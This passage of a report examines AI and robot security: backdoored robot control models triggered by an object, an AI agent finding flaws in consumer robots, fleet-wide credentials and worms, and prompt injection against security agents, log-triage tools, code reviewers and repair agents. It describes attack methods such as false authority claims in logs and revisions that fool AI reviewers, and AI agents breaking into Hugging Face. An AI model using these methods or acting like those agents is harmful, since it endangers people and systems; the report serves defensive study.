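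The 79.8% figure for the real arm measures how much of the model's normal success disappears when the trigger is present, with a reduction if the poisoned model also does worse without the trigger. It is not the share of trials in which the mug made the arm perform a harmful movement. The real arm failed at about 72% of its tasks even without the mug, and the trigger made it much worse. An owner who saw a single failure couldn't tell whether the mug had caused it. Sabotage would be easier to detect on a more reliable robot, but the attacker would also have more to disrupt.

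The researchers trained the model to produce chosen wrong actions, but they mainly measured whether the task failed. The results are therefore good evidence that sabotage can survive fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that an attacker could still control the exact movement afterwards.

### What could an outsider do?

For an attacker with no access to the hospital robot's weights or training, the most important factor is which existing model, if any, the robot's model was built from. If the maker trained a private model from scratch, the attacker has no closely related model to practise on. *ANNIE* reports 10% success with a substitute model, which suggests the attack would be difficult, although the figure comes from a single small test.

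A robot built on a public model is a more realistic target. The attacker could download that model, spend weeks optimising a patch, and stick a printed copy to a stockroom shelf. AI could help, since the agents in *Claudini* improved programs that use gradients to search for adversarial text, and a search for image patches has the same basic structure. If the simulated results carry over to real robots, the robot would most likely fail to pick up the saline or drop it. Somebody could still get hurt, but the attacker would have little control over who or how.

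Directing the arm towards a particular person would be much harder. The best evidence on this is *ANNIE*, which relied on having the target model's weights and on changing the robot's camera images. An outsider who had already broken into the robot's network might be able to change those images, but could perhaps also send movement commands directly, which would be simpler.

An attacker needs patience and access to the supply chain to plant a backdoor. They would have to publish a poisoned model that the maker chose to use, or supply poisoned training examples. After that, triggering the attack might only require leaving a blue mug in the stockroom, which an accomplice could do without any technical skill.

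## Can AI break into a robot's ordinary software, and could the attack spread?

An attacker who can send movement commands directly doesn't need to fool a robot's neural networks. AI tools have already helped people get that kind of access to household robots, and in one case a login copied from one robot lawnmower gave access to 267 of them. There is less evidence about attacks that spread from robot to robot. The researcher behind the best-documented attack of this kind tested it on only two machines, in one room.

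### Three robots and an AI tool

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent called CAI to look for flaws in three consumer robots: a lawnmower (the Hookii Neomow), a motorised exoskeleton that helps people walk (the Hypershell X) and a window cleaner (the HOBOT S7 Pro). Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the Spanish robot security company that built CAI.

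For each robot, the researchers gave CAI the product's name but no manuals or earlier research. CAI looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, wrote exploits. People guided the work and stepped in for safety reasons when the tests reached the manufacturers' cloud services.

CAI got furthest with the lawnmower. It found a debugging service that gave anyone on the same network full control of the mower's computer without a password. The mower's files included a login for the server that passes messages between Hookii and its mowers, and every mower had the same login. The server's administration page still had its default password. CAI logged in, listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The paper doesn't report that the researchers moved anyone else's mower.

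The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range. The researchers converted the phone app back into readable code and found 177 commands, some of which control the motors. They also found a working password for the manufacturer's support mailbox, which held an estimated 3,300 emails. One error in the code might reverse a motor setting while somebody is wearing the device, but they did not test this.

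The window cleaner also accepted commands from any Bluetooth device. CAI tested 16 commands, including motor control, water spray and factory reset. The robot accepted harmless test data as new firmware without checking who had written it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that an attacker up to about 70 metres away could switch off the suction holding the robot to a window. That distance comes from the radio module's datasheet, and they don't report making a robot fall.

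### What do the 38 flaws and seven hours prove?

The researchers counted 38 flaws: nine in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. They rated 30 of them critical or high in severity on a standard scoring system.

The total is somewhat high. The researchers found two of the exoskeleton flaws only by reading code, and they inferred another, an unlocked debugging port on the window cleaner, from the chip's usual settings. A leak of another company's product data appeared only once. Two more entries are privacy complaints. Without these six, 32 flaws remain, and some of those overlap; the lawnmower's unencrypted connection, for example, is listed twice. But the most serious findings don't depend on the count, because the researchers showed that the open debugging service and the shared login worked.

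CAI needed about seven hours, and the researchers estimate that three copies working at once could have finished in about three hours. They estimate that human experts would have needed 33 hours, which would make CAI nearly five times as fast. Neither number is a controlled measurement, and CAI's time includes confirming most of the flaws, but not all of them.

The paper's summary claims that such findings would previously have taken months. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 33 hours for three robots, which is about four working days for one person, although the researchers say the total grows to weeks of professional time when several specialists take part. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results, which fits the 33-hour estimate much better than it fits "months".

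The researchers also conclude that anyone with access to good AI tools can now do this work, but their study included no beginners. The people guiding CAI specialise in hacking robots and may have steered it away from dead ends. A better test would give CAI to people who know nothing about robots and compare their results with those of similar people without it.

Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Alias Robotics also makes a defensive product for robots, the Robot Immune System, and a European grant for that project paid for part of the research. The paper argues that such products must now include AI agents. One co-author works at IOActive, a company that sells security assessments of robots.

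IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), that co-author's account, describes how the company examined more than a dozen robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 flaws, including network services without a login, unencrypted connections and updates that anyone could alter. People therefore found the same kinds of weakness without AI, but AI probably makes looking for them less work. A criminal who would never spend a week on one brand of lawnmower might let an AI agent spend an afternoon on each of 20 brands.

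Manufacturers may not be ready for the resulting reports of security flaws. The researchers tried to contact all three companies, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting such reports. The researchers also chose not to request CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue that companies use to track them, so owners of these robots have no CVE entry to check for a fix.

### Other break-ins, with and without AI

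Other researchers have broken into robots from several more companies, mostly without any reported help from AI.

| Robot | Made public | Found by | What an intruder could do | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 (UniPwn) | September 2025 | Two researchers | Take full control over Bluetooth | None |
| DJI Romo vacuum | February 2026 | An owner | Reach about 7,000 vacuums | A coding assistant helped analyse the vacuum |
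| Hookii, Hypershell and HOBOT robots | March 2026 | Alias Robotics and partners | Send commands to the robots | CAI did much of the search, with human guidance |
| Shark vacuums | July 2026 | One researcher | Command other vacuums in the same cloud region | None |
| Unitree G1 EDU (UniBLEed) | August 2026 | One researcher | Take full control over Bluetooth | None |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | By December 2026 | Three researchers | Watch the cameras and steer the robot | None |

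"None" here means the published accounts don't mention AI. Researchers use coding assistants so routinely that some may not have thought their use worth reporting.

UniPwn and UniBLEed both involve robots from Unitree, a Chinese company whose robot dogs and humanoids are popular in laboratories. Owners set up a robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a catalogue kept by Spain's national cybersecurity agency, an attacker could put a command inside the Wi-Fi settings, and the robot would run it with full administrative rights when its Wi-Fi restarted. The Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids all had this flaw because they shared the software.

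UniBLEed was much harder to carry out. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme worked on the G1 for about three months and found two separate ways to take it over. One began in the service behind the robot's AI chatbot, which let users upload documents for the chatbot to use. The service barely checked uploaded files' names, so an attacker on the same network could place a program in a folder that another part of the robot trusted.

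The other way began over Bluetooth. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But the service decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and send an oversized message that overwrote part of its memory. The robot placed its programs at random positions in memory, one of the defences that stopped many exploits in ExploitGym. To get around this, Laflamme used the chatbot flaw to locate the program being attacked.

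Paganini writes that the attack worked on any G1 in Bluetooth range. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in any robot but the EDU.

The three months spent on the G1 and the seven hours spent on three household robots are not comparable as speeds, because the household robots mostly had no protections to bypass, while Laflamme had to combine several flaws to break into the G1. People have found some flaws in Unitree robots in less time. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws in the Go2 robot dog that Laflamme and another researcher found during seven days of work. Both men later contributed to the Alias study.

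That study therefore provides little evidence about whether AI could find something like UniBLEed unaided. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that it might. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in a test without hints, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). They also found more than 100 new bugs in one component of the Linux kernel. The Hookii mower runs on Linux too, though a kernel bug doesn't necessarily give an attacker a way into a robot.

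The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Modern Robotics reports that anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Through another flaw, an attacker on the local network could cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

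### How many robot flaws can a stranger reach?

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacking conference, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to the group's first analysis, reported by Modern Robotics, attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, such as over Bluetooth. Only eight required physical access to the hardware. The other 229 presumably require an attacker who can already run something on the machine.

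Only 255 of the records (22%) are specific to robots, so the 79.1% doesn't describe robots alone. Of those 255 flaws, attackers could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network with no login and without the user doing anything. The database had confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Manufacturers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it, but owners can't take a fix into account in their plans if they can't find out whether it exists.

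The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect people's physical safety. It stresses that this is its own analysis, not a count of attacks.

These figures describe the flaws that researchers chose to look for and publish. Researchers may well start with a robot's wireless connections, which would raise the share of flaws that work at a distance. A flaw may also count as reachable over a network even if a firewall normally keeps outsiders off that network. The database also has a commercial connection, because the security company VicOne helped build it. Researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the community's "village", according to a description on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests.

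### One credential, a whole fleet

An attack can spread through the cloud service that a fleet shares. Suppose each of the 267 lawnmowers has an independent 1% chance that an attacker gets hold of its login. If every mower had its own login, valid only for itself, the attacker would reach about 2.7 mowers on average. But because they all have the same login, one leak is enough, and the chance of at least one is

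$$1-(1-0.01)^{267} \approx 0.93$$

The attacker would then reach about 249 mowers on average, instead of 2.7. The 1% figure is invented, and a real attacker could do better by buying a mower and taking the login from it.

Giving each robot its own credential is not enough if the server doesn't limit what that credential can do. Shark's vacuums had individual certificates, digital files that prove a device's identity. A researcher known as tokay0 took a vacuum apart and extracted its certificate. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud service let the holder of that certificate send messages to any Shark device in the same region. The service checked that the certificate belonged to a genuine vacuum, but not whether that vacuum should be allowed to control another.

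tokay0 took control of a second vacuum that he had also bought. To estimate how many others were exposed, he watched one region for 24 hours. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. He did not break into those 674,000 vacuums, and the number describes how far an attacker might have got.

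The DJI Romo, a robot vacuum, had a similar weakness. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* describes an owner who used Claude Code to work out how his new vacuum operated so that he could drive it with a video game controller. DJI's server then gave him access to about 7,000 other vacuums, though he had been trying to control only his own. AI helped him understand the vacuum, but he could access the others because DJI had failed to separate its customers' devices.

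A shared service also lets a manufacturer repair every robot at once. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*, SharkNinja acknowledged tokay0's report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when he published it on 13 July. The company fixed it a week later on its own servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. During the four months before the fix, the vacuums remained vulnerable, and owners could have protected them only by taking them offline.

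An attack could also spread from a central point through software updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker alter Unitree's update files without the robots rejecting them. It appeared to affect every model the company sold in February 2026. Nobody had published a way to insert altered files into the real update process. An attacker without such a method would have to deliver the files to each robot separately, but AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* points out that an attacker who had one could change Unitree robots in the field at will. Properly signed updates would prevent this.

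### A worm that passes between robots

A worm can spread from robot to robot without a central server. An infected robot scans for others within wireless range and takes them over, and each of those does the same. Unlike the self-copying prompts that spread among AI agents, this worm is an ordinary program, so it doesn't depend on a language model following its instructions.

Suppose each infected robot comes within range of $c$ others, an attack on an unpatched robot works with probability $p$, and owners have installed the fix on a share $v$ of the robots. Each infected robot then infects, on average,

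$$R = c\,p\,(1-v)$$

others. If each robot meets four that are all vulnerable and infects half of them, $R$ is 2. The first robot infects two, those two infect four, and the tenth generation has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ newly infected robots. If owners have patched 60% of the robots, $R$ falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Counting the first robot, the average total is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

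In this example, the infection stops growing once 50% of the robots are patched. With 40% patched, $R$ is 1.2 and the infection still grows, but so slowly that the tenth generation has only about six robots. So a fix can slow or stop the growth before every owner has installed it.

The total of five is an average, and individual outbreaks would vary widely in size. With 60% of robots patched, each of the four robots that the first infected robot meets has a 20% chance of infection, so there is a 41% chance that none of them is infected. Some other outbreaks would reach well over five robots.

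The growth to 1,024 also requires infected robots to keep meeting uninfected ones. In a laboratory with 20 humanoids, the worm would run out of robots to infect after a few generations. A hospital robot that never leaves its building can't carry the worm to another hospital, but a robot that travels to trade fairs or passes through a repair centre could carry it to robots from other sites.

The shared login gave access to all 267 lawnmowers in one step. A worm with an $R$ of 2 would need eight generations to infect that many. But a manufacturer can close a hole in its cloud service in an afternoon, whereas a worm that needs no server may keep spreading until owners have updated enough of the robots.

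UniBLEed shows that the distinction isn't always clear. Paganini describes how an infected G1 could attack another over Bluetooth, but Laflamme's method also needed Unitree's cloud service to decrypt each new robot's key. In July 2026, Unitree began checking whether an account owned the robot, and The Hacker News reports that this stopped the method from working as Laflamme had demonstrated it. An attacker would now need either the target robot's key or an account linked to that robot. Modern Robotics says Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

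Laflamme tested the spread on two G1s in one room. The test shows that one robot can attack another, but it gives almost no information about $c$ or $p$ in a real workplace, where robots may be switched off, out of range or on a different firmware version. An exploit that overwrites memory can also crash its target instead of taking it over.

The researchers who published UniPwn in 2025 also said it could spread this way. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes their warning of "a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of infected machines that one attacker controls. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says, however, that actual spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots. UniPwn relied partly on keys built into the robots' software, so a worm based on it might not have needed the cloud service,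 and Unitree could not have stopped it by changing its servers alone.

### Robots as spies and entry points

An intruder may want to spy through a robot rather than make it move. Many robots carry cameras, microphones and maps of private buildings, and people expect them to move around. The Hookii mower sent its location to the company every 30 seconds over an unencrypted connection, and stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of its owner's property. The Shark flaw exposed live camera images and home maps on models that had them. Laflamme lists spying through sound and video among the uses of a hijacked G1, along with replacing its onboard AI models and switching off its collision detection.

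Some security concerns involve the manufacturer rather than an intruder. OODA Loop's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that researchers found Unitree's robots sending data to servers in China, and that a study suggested this might be deliberate. Regular transmissions are weak evidence about the purpose, since manufacturers also collect data for maintenance. For a police department that owns one of these robots, though, the transmissions may be a problem whatever their purpose.

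An attacker can also use a robot to get into the network around it. The Hookii mower and the Shark vacuums stored their owners' Wi-Fi passwords as readable text. Somebody who took over the hospital's supply robot would control a computer on the hospital's Wi-Fi, inside the firewall, and could use it to look for other machines with weak logins. The robot would serve the same purpose as the first server in the Hugging Face break-in. The harm would depend on what the robot could reach, so a hospital that kept its robots on a separate network would suffer much less damage.

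Some robots have their own internet connection. The Hookii mower has a mobile data modem that works independently of the owner's Wi-Fi, so a filter on the home router can't block the modem's traffic. The owner also has no documented way to switch the modem off.

*Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025), an earlier study involving Alias Robotics, combined the two roles by running CAI on a Unitree G1 and having it prepare an attack on the manufacturer's cloud service. The AI used the robot only as a computer with a network connection. Because the test stopped at preparation, it shows that a robot can host an attacking agent, but not that the agent would have broken into the service.

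### Has AI attacked robots outside research?

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a harmful attack by AI on a robot outside research. The Romo case came closest because it involved thousands of customers' vacuums and an AI coding agent, but a person was in charge and meant no harm.

There is also little sign that criminals have used the flaws that people found. Modern Robotics reports no public evidence of criminal use of the Shark flaw. As of August 2026, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* attributed all known use of UniBLEed to researchers, despite its title. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed no known exploitation of another critical flaw in the Unitree Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

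Criminals may have had better targets than robots. A stolen password is easier to sell than control of a lawnmower, and there are far more laptops than humanoid robots. Extortion could make robots more attractive targets, because a warehouse that depends on them might pay to get them back. In 2018, IOActive infected two models of humanoid robot with demonstration ransomware that stopped them from working and disabled their factory reset.

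The lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for office computers, because the owner of a robot vacuum that wanders off course will probably assume it malfunctioned. While examining Hookii's server, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues noticed that an outside computer had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. They did not identify the computer, which may have belonged to a supplier or a curious customer.

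The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face got past the defences of a company that noticed them within days. Hookii's server had a factory-set password, so an agent capable of the Hugging Face attack could probably break into it too. The main uncertainty is whether an agent will target such a server, either at someone's direction or on its own.

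## Can defensive AI tools be turned against their owners or outpaced?

Attackers can turn defensive AI tools against their owners, especially when the tools lack extra protection. In one test, instructions on a web page hijacked the AI agent inspecting the page in 128 of 140 attempts. Whether attackers will outpace defenders is less certain. AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them, but it also helped Hugging Face reconstruct a large attack within hours.

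### Why attack a security tool?

A security AI has to read hostile material. An agent that inspects a suspicious website reads whatever the site's owner put there, and an agent that sorts alerts reads logs that contain text written by attackers. For example, if a stranger tries to log in to the hospital robot, the log may record the username they typed. They can type a message addressed to the AI instead of a name, and the hospital's logging system will pass it to the AI.

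Such a tool often has wide access as well. It may be able to read logs from every machine, run commands, change code or disconnect computers. Attackers already value security software for this reason, and the group that corrupted LiteLLM got in through a vulnerability scanner. A security agent also routinely encounters exploits and runs unusual commands, so a malicious command may look like part of its job.

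### An inspector hijacked by the site it inspects

In *Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested CAI, the agent that later found the flaws in the robot lawnmower, by having it examine a web server they controlled. The server first gave an ordinary reply, then sent a page with an instruction that looked like evidence of a security flaw. CAI's harness marked the page as outside data, but CAI still treated the instruction as a discovery, decoded a disguised command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the attacker control of the computer CAI was running on.

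The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each and succeeded in 91.4% of attempts, in about 20 seconds on average. Every variant worked at least once, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate.

They then added four layers of protection: a sandbox, a filter for incoming web pages, a block on writing suspicious scripts, and checks on the model's inputs and outputs. With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. But nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the new defences, and one filter looked for a phrase that appeared in some of the test attacks. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that such filters would do much worse against an attacker who adapts. The sandbox is more promising because it limits the damage even if the attack isn't detected.

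### Tools that sort alerts, review code and write patches

Security teams also use AI to label alerts, summarise incidents and recommend responses. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on invented logs, adding injections to the 120 malicious entries in each test. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry labelled harmless. A false claim of authority, such as a note that an administrator had approved the entry, worked on 68% of the malicious entries when the tool had no defences.

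Summaries were easier to corrupt. Text that imitated the log's formatting led the model to leave out or play down the attack in 96% of cases. The model almost never labelled the attack harmless outright, so a program that checked only for that label would have missed the problem. The best defence cut the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. These figures come from one small, old model, so they are poor estimates for current products.

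AI code reviewers running on newer models also make mistakes. On open-source projects, outsiders can propose changes, and an AI reviewer may approve them or explain what is wrong. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an attacking agent that exploited these explanations by fixing the problem the reviewer named while keeping the code vulnerable. In one case, the reviewer objected that a file server let visitors reach files outside its public folder. The agent closed one route to those files but left another, through links inside the folder, and the reviewer approved the change.

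The test used 159 real vulnerabilities, with up to five rounds of review for each. Claude Sonnet 5 approved exploitable code in 20.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15.7%. When the attacker could also edit the description of the change and reply to the reviewer, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 44.0%. Without those added abilities, its rate fell from 20.8% to 11.9% when the attacker saw only the verdict, not the location of the problem or an explanation. However, honest contributors need those details too.

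Gong and colleagues then tried stricter reviewers on the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5. Telling Sonnet 5 to check whether a change removed the root cause stopped 23 of them, and switching to Fable 5.1 stopped 18. None of the reviewers rejected a genuine fix. However, the researchers didn't rerun the ordinary reviewer on the same cases, and it might have stopped some of the attacks by chance the second time. Even the attacker with the extra powers succeeded in only 20 of those 33 cases.

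An attacker can also hide a flaw behind misleading comments in the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) did this in *ALIBI* with a success rate above 90% against four AI detectors that used older or smaller models. When Gong and colleagues tested the same method, it succeeded in only 1.3% of cases against either reviewer. Newer models may be harder to fool this way, but the tests also had different limits. Wu and Nita-Rotaru allowed up to 60 comments for each flaw, while Gong and colleagues allowed five attempts.

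An AI that repairs software can be tricked into adding a security flaw. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, wrote 750 hostile bug reports. Each described a real bug and added a harmless-looking requirement that would create a security hole. On average, repair agents running on three models fixed the bug and added the hole in 51.7% of cases, and the resulting code passed the project's tests. An AI judge that read the reports beforehand classified only 62.3% correctly. Adding checks of the finished patches raised this to 65.9%.

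The researchers kept only reports that had worked on another repair agent, which probably raised the success rate. But a real attacker could select reports the same way, so a project that lets an agent publish its own repairs would take a serious risk.

### Decoys for an attacking AI

Defenders can also use prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, which protects a computer by running fake services that look easy to break into. When an attacking agent exploits one, Mantis replies with instructions hidden from human readers. Because Mantis waits for the break-in, it is less likely to target an innocent visitor.

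Mantis can send an attacker's AI agent into an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names, which wastes the attacker's time and money. It can also trick the agent into running a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's computer.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three deliberately vulnerable machines against three attacking agents that used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents broke in about 90% of the time without Mantis and less than 3% of the time with it. Mantis trapped or hijacked them in about 95% of runs. The machines had real flaws that were very easy to exploit, which made the test harder for Mantis.

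Those models are two years old, and newer ones resist known injections much better. Mantis might still work against criminals who use cheap open models, since Kurakin's teams eventually hijacked such models on nearly every task. But an attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what a counterattack can reach.

Hacking back is also legally and ethically risky, because the attacking computer may belong to someone other than the attacker. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes and coordinated through public services, so a counterattack might have hit an uninvolved company. The endless folders avoid most of this risk.

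### How Hugging Face used AI in its defence

During the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used a language model to separate real security alerts from daily noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company then gave AI agents the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

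That is good evidence that AI can speed up an investigation, though the company made the estimate itself, with no human team for comparison. Detection didn't prevent the damage, and the attack ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The company first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

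Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The same safeguards stop many customers from attacking others, as OpenAI's filters did in ExploitGym. Giving approved security teams wider access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, could reduce the conflict between stopping attackers and helping defenders, but teams must get approval before an emergency.

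Running an open model has its own risk, because an attacker can plant injections in the logs it reads. A later GLM model was among those that Kurakin's teams easily hijacked. Hugging Face doesn't report any such injection, but a company that follows its advice should keep the model away from live systems while it reads an attacker's logs.

### Who gains more from AI?

Defenders can use AI to search their own software for flaws before criminals do. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software. By early June, they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). AI can also write patches. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run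 by the US defence research agency DARPA, as a demonstration of automatic patching.

Finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in early November, of which 217 (0.6%) were marked "fixed". Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

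The 0.6% figure makes repairs look slower than they are. In September, only 2,736 of the 26,153 findings had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that the public figures cover only open-source software, so they leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Still, there were only 202 fixes in September, which suggests that checking and repairing flaws is now the slow part of the work.

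The delay can help attackers, who may learn about a flaw from a warning or a published fix before everyone has installed it. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that by October attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program, that researchers had found with Mythos.

Attackers also need only one way in. If a system has 20 exploitable flaws and its owner repairs each with an independent chance of 95%, the chance of repairing them all is

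$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Defenders have a similar advantage after a break-in, because the intruder has to avoid every alarm. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of setting one off, an attack with 1,000 actions triggers at least one about 63% of the time:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Both sets of numbers are invented, but they show why "one flaw is enough" doesn't settle the question. A large group of fast, noisy agents may get in more easily but also be easier to notice. Defenders then have to respond to the alarm before the agents finish.

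### The contest between attackers and defenders

Balassone and colleagues, some of whom work at Alias Robotics, compared AI attackers with AI defenders in 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending a vulnerable computer and another attacking the other team's identical computer. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

| What counted as success | Successes among 46 teams | Share |
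|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Repairing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repairing a flaw and keeping all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Doing both and keeping the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders had the higher success rate when a single repair counted as success. That lead disappeared once they also had to keep their services running, and attackers had the higher rate under the strictest rule. The difference between the two sides was not statistically significant in either of these last two cases. The researchers describe this as near-parity, but with only 46 teams, the results are also compatible with a sizeable advantage for either side.

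The two jobs also differed in difficulty, because defenders started with full administrative access while attackers had only a network address. Some defenders may have kept the opponent out only because the attacking agent was incompetent, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. The contest is therefore weak evidence about whether AI favours attackers or defenders, but better evidence that repairing a flaw is easier than repairing it without breaking something else.

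### When the patched computer is a robot

Of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw, 14 failed to keep all their services available. Defending agents often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login. Teams lost points for this in the contest, but a similar mistake on the hospital robot could cut the connection to the planner and leave the robot parked in front of a fire door.

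A correct patch can also be dangerous if it is applied at the wrong time. A robot arm might drop what it is holding when its motor controller restarts. The Hypershell exoskeleton could stop supporting its wearer mid-step, and a window cleaner that lost suction during a restart could fall, just as it might in an attack. A patch that makes a program respond even slightly more slowly could also affect a moving robot.

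Waiting is also risky, and researchers can confirm a fix for only about half of the published flaws in robots. A sensible compromise is to let AI write and test patches on a copy of the software, then install them on one docked robot before the rest of the fleet. This takes longer than a live repair, so the owner could disconnect the vulnerable service in the meantime if the robot can work safely without it.

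### Should robots carry their own defensive agents?

In their study of household robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose putting defensive AI agents on the robots themselves. An agent would learn how its robot normally behaves and look for signs of attack, such as unusual Bluetooth connections. It would write and install fixes while the robot kept working, for example by replacing a shared password or closing an open debugging service. Agents across a fleet would also warn one another about attacks.

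An onboard agent could respond even if an attacker had cut the robot's internet connection, and it could compare network traffic with what the motors were doing. Closing the lawnmower's debugging service would have blocked the first step of CAI's attack. But the researchers present no working version or test, and Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the idea.

The agent would also be an unusually valuable target. Its job would require it to read messages from strangers and have permission to change the robot's software. An attacker could use an injection to make it "repair" the robot by switching off obstacle avoidance or installing the attacker's program. If the agents trusted one another's warnings, one hijacked robot could pass a false repair to the whole fleet, much as an infected OpenClaw agent passes on its set-up steps. An attacker could also make small changes over several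 weeks so that the agent came to treat them as normal.

False alarms would add up as well. Suppose a hospital chain has 500 robots, each working 16 hours a day, and an agent wrongly stops its robot once in 10,000 working hours. The chain would have

$$\frac{500 \times 16}{10{,}000} = 0.8$$

false stops a day. That might be acceptable for robots carrying laundry, but not for exoskeletons.

Limiting what the agent can do would make it much safer. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system in which a separate policy program restricts a security AI to a fixed set of actions, so even a successful injection can't trigger any others. It cites industrial standards from NIST and the IEC that already restrict automatic responses in this way. On the hospital robot, the agent might be able to alert staff, block a network connection the robot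 doesn't need for safe movement, or send the robot a request to park. It could not install software, change motor settings or alter the safety stop.

An attacker who hijacked this agent could still cause false alarms or make the robot park when a patient needed its delivery. The restrictions would also prevent the live repairs that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues want. Until somebody tests those repairs on moving robots, against attackers who know about the agent, a hospital has better reason to use an onboard agent to raise alarms than to make repairs.

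## What protects people when a robot's AI is compromised?

The most dependable protection is a safety stop and a speed limit that the AI can't change, because they work the same way whoever controls the AI. Software checks catch many harmful plans before the robot moves, but later tests found that one of the best-known checks is much weaker than its designers reported. A safeguard that only prevents collisions won't stop a hijacked robot from taking a patient's saline to the wrong place.

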